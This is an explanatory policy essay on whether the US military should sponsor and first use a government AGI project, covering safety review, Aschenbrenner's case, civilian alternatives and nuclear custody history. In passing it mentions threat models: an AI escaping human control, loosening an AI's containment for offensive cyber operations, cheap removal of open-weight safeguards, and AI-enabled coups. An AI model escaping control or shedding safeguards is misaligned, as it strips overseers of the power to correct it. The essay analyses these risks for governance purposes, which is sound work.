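# When the Military Is Both Sponsor and First User of a Government AGI Project

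## The four roles in a government AGI project and how they can be joined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies now build the most capable AI systems, and governments buy access to them much as other customers do. Under some proposals in the United States, the government would instead build AGI itself, or take charge of the companies closest to building it, to keep a rival such as China from building it first. If national security is the reason for the project, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably pay for it and be the first to use the AGI. They might also judge whether the AGI is safe. People disagree about whether that arrangement is prudent or reckless, and much of the disagreement is about which body does which job.

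### AGI and model weights

Definitions of AGI vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes each contributor's own definition, but most of these share four elements: the system does valuable tasks, does them at least as well as a person could, covers a general range of tasks, and works with some autonomy. No standard test exists for any of these elements, so the people running a government project would have considerable freedom to decide when they had reached AGI, or to deny that they had.

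The federal government's use of "super intelligence" can cause confusion. Specialists use "superintelligence" for something well beyond AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) reserves it for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity. In September, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described President Trump as trying to rebrand AI in general with this existing term of art. By November the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), so a Pentagon announcement about super intelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot.

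A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove the developer's limits. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A developer that hands over its weights can still write rules for their use, but it no longer has a practical way to enforce them.

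### Who does what

The sponsor pays for the project and sets its goals. The builder trains the models and holds their weights. The first user gets the finished system before anyone else and decides what to use it for. The reviewer judges whether a system is safe enough to train further or to use.

The reviewer's job is the easiest to underestimate, because it starts before there is a product. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. She points out that catastrophic risks could arise during training or while only the project's own staff have the model. A spy could steal the weights, a developer could misuse the system, or the system could escape human control. A safety check just before release would miss all of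 these. Her design has technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance. The reports go to a board of technical experts, an internal audit team, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Congress would give the board legal authority to block the training of a new model or an expansion of what a system may do, because without it the board could only advise.

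The table shows who holds each role in five arrangements. The entries describe the usual case, and real projects blur them.

| Arrangement | Sponsor | Builder | First user | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab that sells to the military | Investors and customers, the Pentagon among them | The lab | The lab's own staff | The lab, plus voluntary government testing |
| Defense contractor | The Pentagon | The contractor | The military | Pentagon testing offices |
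| Civilian agency | The agency, with money from Congress | The agency's laboratories and contractors | The agency, or the military if the product is a weapon | The agency, or a separate regulator |
| Wartime project (the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs) | The US Army | The Army, through universities and companies under contract | The Army's air forces | The project's own scientists and officers |
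| Intelligence agency project | The agency, from a classified budget | The agency and cleared contractors | The agency | The agency, with some oversight by inspectors general and congressional committees |

Roles are joined when one agency, or one chain of command, holds two or more of them. A private lab already joins several, since it builds the model, uses it first and does most of the safety review. A defense project would combine a different set of roles in an organization that has weapons and can classify information about its mistakes.

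The military is not currently an early user, at least on its everyday systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Anthropic's model Claude at home and says he or she can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, or connect the portal to an inbox. This is one person's impression, but it fits with the Pentagon being one customer among many. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the military as largely renting its AI, with little ability to inspect or control the models. Even when the Pentagon sponsors a system, it may not own it. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military uses for targeting, but the data company Palantir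 owns it and licenses it back.

Separate offices can still belong to one chain of command. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government systems, is part of the Department of Defense. If the NSA reviewed a model that the Army had paid for, both organizations would answer to the secretary of defense. Every executive branch project would count as joined if sharing a superior were enough, since all the agencies answer to the president, so it is more useful to ask who is the lowest official in charge of both offices. In an intelligence agency's own project that is the agency's director, and in a Pentagon program it is the secretary. If the Department of Energy built a system and the Pentagon used it, only the president would be in charge of both, and a dispute between two cabinet secretaries is at least hard to settle quietly. An outside board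 with powers from Congress would put part of the review outside that chain of command, though how far outside would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its members.

### Why a national security case pulls the roles together

The simplest reason is that Congress funds most national security work through the defense budget, which also contains most of the money for intelligence. An agency that requests billions of dollars for computing from that budget has to name a military need, and the office that named the need expects to receive the result. The available legal powers also tie such a project to defense. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct companies to give priority to defense orders. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use it to make companies accept AI contracts and to control the supply of computing, which could amount to a ban on large training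 runs anywhere else. Lawyers dispute whether that would work without approval from Congress or the courts, but a president who wanted to try it would have to call the project a matter of national defense, even if it also had other purposes.

A project that fears foreign spies will want cleared staff in secure buildings. The fear is reasonable. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep a determined state from stealing model weights unless the government helps. The Pentagon runs most federal background checks for clearances, so the system's eventual user would help decide who could build it. Outside reviewers would also need clearances to inspect a classified model, and most experts who have them got them by working for the agencies concerned. Clearance requirements only tend to give the military this influence, since the Department of Energy clears its own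 people for nuclear work and could presumably do the same for AI.

The purposes that advocates give for an AGI project also affect which agencies use the system first. A congressional commission proposed in 2024 "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", even though he heads a civilian department. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both as examples of a nuclear comparison that she thinks is leading AI policy astray. In Barnett and Scher's scenario of a "US National Project", the government races to develop advanced AI and then has to turn its lead into a decisive advantage over other countries. They consider the plan unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt. If a rival is the reason for building the system, the first uses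 planned for it will be those that help against that rival, and the agencies that do that work will be the first to get it.

Current policy already joins the first user and the reviewer to some degree. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 on AI in US defense and intelligence agencies, directs those agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires rigorous testing of the same systems, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Both instructions may be sound, but an agency that is behind on adoption has a reason to count a slow test as an unnecessary barrier.

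The military does not have to lead a government AGI project. The Apollo program had a Cold War purpose, and the United States gave it to NASA, a civilian agency. NASA paid for the spacecraft, directed their construction, flew them and decided when they were safe to fly. Civilian control kept the military out of the lead but left the four roles about as joined as they would have been in an Army program.

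### What exists in December 2026

The US government has no publicly known project to build AGI, but it has several of the pieces. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts for national security work in July 2025. Commercial models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks under agreements made in 2026. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the number of GenAI.mil users as of July 2026. Under a June 2026 executive order, the NSA decides which models are advanced enough for voluntary government testing before release. The closest thing to a civilian counterpart is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research.

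Two developments in 2026 could change how these roles are joined. In June, Trump spoke in favor of a "partnership" between the government and the AI companies, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, understood as partial public ownership. Owning shares would make the government a kind of sponsor, while the companies would remain the builders. In mid-September, Trump announced a new agency called AI Force, which Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes as his response to industry leaders who had spoken of a need to slow AI development. The agency could one day house a government AGI project, but its announcement is not evidence that one has begun.

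The project could also be secret, as the Manhattan Project was. Secrecy may be harder now, because Barnett and Scher note that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes large AI projects fairly visible to other countries. A smaller program that adapted an existing model for classified use would be much easier to hide.

### Military-civil fusion in China

China's frontier AI comes from companies, though American arguments for a national project often assume that China already has something like one. The assumption rests largely on military-civil fusion, the state's policy of moving technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, counts seven leading developers in CNAS (2026): Alibaba, Baidu,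 DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The state partly sponsors leading developers through investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing, which help them sustain heavy losses, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China.

China's military certainly wants to be a customer. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes the procurement records that the House committees collected. An October 2024 notice called for Zhipu's models on a military office network, and a July 2026 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack". The committees identified no live operation that had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times,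 though nobody has said publicly what the visitors discussed. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu.

It is not publicly known whether the military tells any of these labs what to build, and evidence that it uses their models cannot settle the question. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a military unit can run the model without the company's help or even its knowledge. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026), but this is not evidence that the Chinese military directs OpenAI. The House committees' chairmen go further than their evidence on military direction when they write that Chinese developers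 increasingly "answer to Beijing". State money and party pressure could well make that broadly true, but it would not show that the army is the sponsor or that it gets the best models before anyone else.

### Where the views part

Some proposals for the United States would put an AGI project under the defense establishment, others under a civilian agency, and others would have no national project. Their supporters disagree on five questions.

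1. Does a military first user change what the project builds and deploys first? Drug discovery and cyberattack may draw on the same underlying model, but someone has to decide which gets the computing power and the engineers.
2. Who can refuse a use? In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, holds that no single private company should set the military's rules. Inside a government project there might be no company in a position to object.
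3. How much has to be secret? Weights that a foreign spy would want to steal need protection. Test results that embarrass the sponsor are another matter, and the same classification stamp can cover both.
4. Who reviews safety, and can that body stop the project? A reviewer under the sponsor's command can have every technical skill and still lack the standing to say no.
5. How much control does the president gain? The president alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of AI companies, who decide more or less alone when to release a model. A government project would take that decision away from them, and the design of the project would determine whether it passed to several people or to one.

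## The case for a project run by the defense establishment

People who want the defense establishment to run an AGI project usually begin by comparing AGI to nuclear weapons. No company commands a nuclear arsenal, and they see no reason a company should command a technology that could matter more in a war. Several say they would oppose this much government involvement in almost any other industry.

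### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known version of this case is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that superintelligence would give whichever country had it a decisive economic and military advantage. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks that once officials understand what the labs are building, they will not leave it to a startup, just as they would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He stresses that this is mainly a forecast, but he also thinks the government would be right to step in.

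He begins by claiming that superintelligence will be a weapon before it is anything else. He expects it to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He would first use it to defend against threats such as superhuman hackers, engineered pathogens, and drone swarms that could destroy the US nuclear deterrent in a surprise attack. Some defense analysts take the military premise seriously without drawing his conclusion. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might allow a "splendid first cyber strike" on an enemy's networks. Mitre also warned that the race for AGI could itself start a conflict, and asked the government to experiment with the technology and plan for emergencies.

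Aschenbrenner also thinks no private company can keep the weights of a superintelligence from a state that makes stealing them its top priority. Protecting them would require help from the intelligence agencies, guards at the data centers, and severe restrictions on the researchers: extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, and less freedom to leave. He considers the risk of theft almost enough by itself to justify a government project. It is a strong argument for the government to guard the weights, but a weaker one for the government to direct the project, since defense contractors already keep classified designs on their own premises under government security rules.

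Aschenbrenner also finds it plausible that the chief executive of a lab with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and that an unvetted employee might go rogue without anyone noticing. He would rather rely on the constitution, the courts, elections, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He points out that the US military could already seize power, and that these institutions have prevented this for more than two centuries. He calls this a "Burkean" argument, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones. He says the labs' own governance arrangements failed their first test, presumably meaning OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

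A single project could also slow down for safety, which competing companies would find hard. Aschenbrenner imagines a team with ambiguous test results that has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as it receives intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions and wants one chain of command to make them. He is confident that the government would make them better than startups would, but not that it would make them well.

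Civilian uses would come once the danger passed. Boeing developed bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner, and private companies built nuclear power stations after a government project produced the first chain reaction. Aschenbrenner expects the companies in the project to sell civilian superintelligence in much the same way, while its military uses stay with the government.

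Aschenbrenner expects the labs and cloud companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture whose relationship with the Pentagon resembles that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a commentator's review of the essay, describes the plan as the largest peacetime nationalization in American history, but Aschenbrenner writes that researchers need not become government employees. The government would sponsor the project, the joint venture would build the AGI, and the defense agencies would be its first users. The project's own chain of command would make decisions about safety. The arrangement would be looser than nuclear practice in one respect, because private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. Aschenbrenner concedes that his version would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

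### His forecasts and the record by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *New Yorker* article that credits him with several correct predictions: AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks, trouble for traditional software companies, Chinese spying on AI companies, and spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defense budget. He expected superintelligence by 2030, which no longer looks early, since *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts now think it could arrive in 2027.

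Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Spies have targeted the labs, but that does not show how much they obtained, so this forecast is harder to score.

Events have matched Aschenbrenner's political forecast less closely than his technical ones, but it could still prove right. He put the start of the project between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and the leading labs to merge. The most visible federal program so far is the Genesis Mission, for which agencies have committed just over $5 billion across 278 research projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Aschenbrenner expected officials to act when the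 evidence of AI's power became overwhelming. Much of that evidence now exists, but the government has responded mostly by buying models from the companies and testing them. He did warn that the government would be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought official sluggishness had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

Aschenbrenner now has a financial stake in related predictions. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 24 investor letter in which Aschenbrenner argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that 2027 could bring roughly three years of progress. His hedge fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. A government project that bought chips and power on a wartime scale would probably benefit the data center suppliers the fund has invested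 in.

### The commission's recommendation and what Congress did

The proposal reached Congress in November 2024, five months after the essay. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put its call for an AGI Manhattan Project first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 members approved the report. The recommendation is a few lines long and includes two specific measures.

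The commission recommended broad multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch, along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. A company is more likely to build a huge data center for the government if the contract does not depend on a new vote every year. The commission also recommended that the secretary of defense assign a "DX" rating to goods that AI development needs. DX is the higher of the two priority ratings that the government can attach to defense orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, including ordinary military orders, so a maker of electrical transformers with a three-year waiting list would have to move the AI project to the front. The commission did not say which department should run the project, but the rating would have given the Pentagon some influence over it in any case.

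Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had. Asked about losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks but said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. He said the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had fallen behind. This reasoning would justify the program whether or not China was racing to build AGI.

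Congress has asked one group of Pentagon leaders to plan both the adoption of AGI and the evaluation of its risks, though it has not made the Pentagon the sponsor of an AGI project. The annual defense policy law enacted on December 18, 2025 requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the bill's final text requires the committee to write Pentagon policy for systems that approach or achieve AGI, study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and assess how commanders could override an AI system. The deputy secretary of defense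 and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the other members the bill lists are also senior officers and Pentagon officials.

### *America's Superintelligence Project*

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) gives a more detailed plan. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and lab researchers. Many of the sources are anonymous and the published text has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check its most alarming claims.

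The main argument for a defense-run project is that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, the United States has no real lead to protect, because each American advance may reach China's military before it reaches the Pentagon. Physical security was also weak. Former special forces operators who toured a data center worth about $2 billion described an attack on it that would cost $20,000 to $30,000. The site's security chief estimated that the attack would put the center out of action for at least six months. The cheapest versions of that attack were easy to block, but other weaknesses would take years to fix. For example, one Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the chips that monitor and manage servers, which makes it an attractive target for sabotage. Harris and Harris conclude that the government cannot bring existing data centers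 up to the necessary standard and would have to build new ones.

They do not think defenses would be enough. The project would need a counterintelligence team that attacked rival AI programs from the first day, and it would give that team each useful new AI capability as soon as it was ready. Intelligence about rivals would influence which capabilities the researchers developed next. The security agencies would therefore be using the system long before it was finished. A footnote mentions that the project might loosen the containment of an AI system so that it could support offensive cyber operations. The first user's needs would then directly weaken a safety measure.

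Even so, after speaking to officials from dozens of agencies, Harris and Harris concluded that the overseer would probably have to be the Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon. The department has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear nonproliferation. The NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the defense research agency DARPA would support it. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, so companies would build the AI under government supervision. Private investors would pay for much of the computing and share in the profits from any model that was safe to sell. Public money would go to what investors have little reason to fund, such as security, research on controlling AI, and oversight.

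They worry a great deal about oversight. They write that the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Secrecy makes this worse by keeping the group in charge small. Their remedies borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. Several people might have to approve major decisions independently, and overseers would talk to researchers directly rather than through managers. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. A technical officer with authority over development and deployment would watch for loss of control and report to the project's leaders, who would be under pressure to stay ahead of China.

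### More and less military versions

CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* is unusually direct about combining the roles of sponsor and first user. Jake Kwon, an Army major general, and Benjamin Jensen, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recall that the Army built and guarded the Manhattan Project's secret cities. They propose that reserve and National Guard units help build data centers and power plants while Army counterintelligence teams protect the sites. They also want the Army to be the first of the armed services to use AI at scale, including for artillery and military planning. They propose tests of how well models do military tasks but do not say who would judge whether a model was too dangerous to use. Pentagon policy has moved in the same direction. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms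 Race." That Was the Point*, quotes a January 2026 memorandum that orders the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a 2026 Alexander Hamilton Society paper by Benson Pham, then a political science student, makes a milder proposal. Pham argues that the Genesis Mission gives scientists a platform but has no way to bring in private companies at scale or to solve their shortages of power and capital. He would add a National AGI Consortium with a federal charter, a board with a majority of company members, and oversight by the Department of Defense. His main precedent is SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium of the 1980s and 1990s. Its 14 member companies together paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the Pentagon paid the other half. Critics of industrial policy warn that companies would capture the consortium. To prevent this, Pham proposes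 competitive contracts, independent audits, and a requirement that Congress renew the consortium every five years. The consortium could not develop proprietary AGI products, so it would be closer to a defense-supervised support program than to a Manhattan Project.

Others would keep a national project in reserve. Mark Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, favors faster military adoption of AI, but he also wants a treaty with China because he thinks nobody can win a race to an uncontrollable system. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) says that nationalization or a "Manhattan-scale project" may become necessary if AGI development threatens the constitutional order. A 2026 strategy from the research organization RAND is similar. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarizes it as advice to spend money now to keep options open, since nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence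 will go.

### How much faster a national project could go

Supporters assume that a national project would speed up AI development. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate of the speedup, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025). The estimate assumes that the government pools the private sector's AI chips and spends the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. That share was 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and 0.8 percent for Apollo, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict such a project.

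Their first calculation takes three years of spending at Apollo's level and asks how much computing a 100-day training run could then use, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the bracket accounts for chips improving by 30 percent a year at the same price. The 2.2×10¹⁰ is the computing power that a dollar bought with Nvidia's H100 chip. The 0.4 reflects chips doing useful work 40 percent of the time, and the final 2 reflects the use of less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. A second method gives about 3×10²⁹ by projecting Nvidia's sales and assuming that the project gets most of the AI chips in the country, the equivalent of 27 million H100s.

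Berg and Ho estimate that the project could carry out a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but new gas plants planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to move the project ahead of other customers. However, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and an increase this large normally requires many smaller experiments that more money cannot speed up.

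If AI infrastructure spending now rivals the defense budget, private investors are already spending several times what Berg and Ho assumed the government would. Government money would therefore add less than it would have in 2025, and most of the gain would come from combining the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that this would provide four to five times the computing power of the largest single project, or about one year of progress. Any agency with the legal power to combine the chips could get the same gain, so the estimate supports a national project more than a military one. It also covers only computing power, not whether anyone could control the resulting model.

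### Would the existing checks still work?

The weakest premise of the case is that the institutions that restrain the US military would also restrain whoever controlled its AGI. Those institutions depend on large numbers of people. An illegal order fails when officers refuse to carry it out, and a coup needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. An AI system that could do their work would make their refusal matter less. Aschenbrenner makes this point himself, but only about companies. He explains in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without the employees' help because AI would already have automated most of their jobs. A president or defense secretary who controlled such a system would have the same advantage.

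Someone can distrust both AI executives and the security agencies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies, but one of his complaints is that they are embedding themselves in the "Security State". The Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent because Congress and even the vice president did not know about it.

Aschenbrenner replies that somebody will have this power, and that a president, unlike a company's chief executive, must face elections, courts and Congress. He would not repeat the secrecy of the 1940s. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials and thinks including allied democracies in the project would provide a further check. Harris and Harris add that an American project could at least have democratic oversight, whereas Xi Jinping would in practice control superintelligence under the Chinese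 Communist Party.

This is a good answer to anyone who would leave superintelligence to a single unregulated company. It is less useful for choosing between the Pentagon and a civilian agency, because Congress and the courts would oversee both. The reply also departs in part from Aschenbrenner's original argument, which starts from institutions that have lasted for centuries. The confirmation rules and allied partners he suggests would be new, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like. Harris and Harris insist that the new checks must exist before the project needs them. They also acknowledge that checks take time to develop and slow the work down, which is a serious drawback for a project meant to stay ahead of China.

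## The case for a civilian builder

Someone can accept that the state should build AGI and still not want the Pentagon to run the project. A civilian agency could build the system and supply it to hospitals, laboratories and other departments as well as the armed forces. Supporters hope that an agency with many customers would not let any one of them decide what it builds. The United States tried a version of this with the atomic bomb after 1945, but within about 15 years the military held nine-tenths of the bombs.

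### An Apollo program for AGI

In April 2025, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) responded to the congressional commission that had called for an AGI Manhattan Project. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, agree that the United States needs AGI, but they would model a national program on Apollo. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of the economy a year, or $100 billion today, so their disagreement with the commission is not about money.

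The Manhattan Project had one product, but Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be useful in so many fields that a country will gain more from using it widely than from inventing it. They think it is dangerous to treat AGI as a "wonder weapon" that guarantees victory just by existing. If they are right, a secret project would shut out most of the people who could use the technology to make the country stronger. Aschenbrenner believes nearly the opposite. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and if so, teaching small businesses to use AI is irrelevant.

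They also worry about public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. They expect a secret military AGI project to turn the public against AI in the same way. But a civilian agency developed American nuclear power, which weakens the example. Civilian ownership did not stop people from associating nuclear power with bombs, perhaps because the same agency made the bombs.

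The program they describe has seven aims. It would spread AI through education and local advice offices for small businesses, and build applications for schools, health care, government services and cyber defense. It would fund safety and security work, a national collection of training data, new power stations, and research on alternatives to today's language models. The last aim is diplomacy with China, which they think would find an open scientific program less threatening than a military one.

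All this would give the program a purpose other than war and keep most of its work open. Chessen and Martell do not say which agency would build the AGI, who would hold the weights, or whether the Pentagon could have a model before the public did. They expect the data collection to serve both defense and civilian uses. They would also limit openness, because they want strong protection against theft for models that may cost $100 billion to train.

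### Public AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Pascal, a former White House official, start from a different worry, the government's dependence on a few companies. They point to Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces. They think no private citizen should be able to undermine US policy in a war, and they expect the danger to grow as the armed forces come to rely on AI.

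Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the government build and own parts of the AI supply chain, which they divide into hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. The government would run its own data centers, train its own models for national security and other public purposes, and hire engineers instead of consultants. Private AI companies would continue to operate, but under rules like those for public utilities. The United States once barred railroads from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal, because a railroad would favor its own coal. Sitaraman and Pascal would similarly separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, and would require each to serve all customers on equal terms.

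Sitaraman and Pascal set a demanding standard for "public". In 2024 the Department of Energy wanted $455 million for FASST, an AI program that would have used the department's supercomputers for science and national security. They thought the program was a step in the right direction but too small and too reliant on private infrastructure.

These walls would separate the government from its suppliers and the suppliers from one another, but not the public builder from the military user. A rule that companies must serve everyone might even make it harder for a company to refuse the Pentagon. Sitaraman and Pascal would probably accept that, since they want elected governments to set national security policy and expect Congress, the courts and the press to watch a public builder more closely than a private one. Anyone more worried about the military customer than the private supplier needs a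 further safeguard, and the history of the atomic bomb suggests how strong it would have to be.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In the fall of 1945 the Army still ran the bomb program. The May-Johnson bill, which the Army supported, would have let serving officers sit on the part-time board of a new atomic agency and hold its two top management jobs. Congress instead chose a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time civilian commissioners and a civilian general manager, took ownership of the weapons, the nuclear material and the plants.

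The Department of Defense's once top-secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) gives the reasons of those who supported civilian control. They thought scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians and that other countries would find a civilian agency less alarming. They also held that the Constitution required that civilians answerable to the president control such a force.

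The military kept several forms of influence over the civilian AEC, and Congress oversaw the whole program through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with members from both houses. Senator Arthur Vandenberg won an amendment that created a Military Liaison Committee, because he did not want either the armed forces or Congress to face "a single closed door". A serving officer had to head the AEC's weapons division. The president could order the AEC to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it. Above all, the law made the common defense and security the AEC's "paramount objective". *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983), the Department of Energy's own history, concludes that weapons were therefore the agency's first priority.

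The AEC inherited few bombs when it took over on January 1, 1947. When its chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman that April, the written report left the number of bombs blank. Lilienthal told him aloud that there were about 13, none of them assembled.

### How the military got the bombs

The dispute that followed was about custody, or physical possession, rather than the authority to order the bomb's use, which belonged to the president. In the later 1950s, though, Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some situations, such as the air defense of the United States. In November 1947 the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces needed "actual custody" to be ready at all times. Lilienthal replied that the military had no experience of storing or maintaining the weapons. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los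 Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military.

In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols drafted the military's best argument for taking custody of the atomic stockpile. He wanted one chain of command from the president to the units that would fight, because confusion might keep a weapon with "two masters" from arriving. He added that soldiers cannot rely on a weapon they have never handled. The Soviet blockade of Berlin began that June, and on July 21 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, saying in public that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter to Forrestal he also cited the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the world situation. According to Forrestal, Truman had said he might reconsider the matter after the fall elections.

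The refusal preserved less civilian control than it seemed to. At one storage site, Baker, the AEC had 11 employees and the military had about 500. By 1950 military staff inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs under AEC supervision, so the argument that they lacked the skill no longer held.

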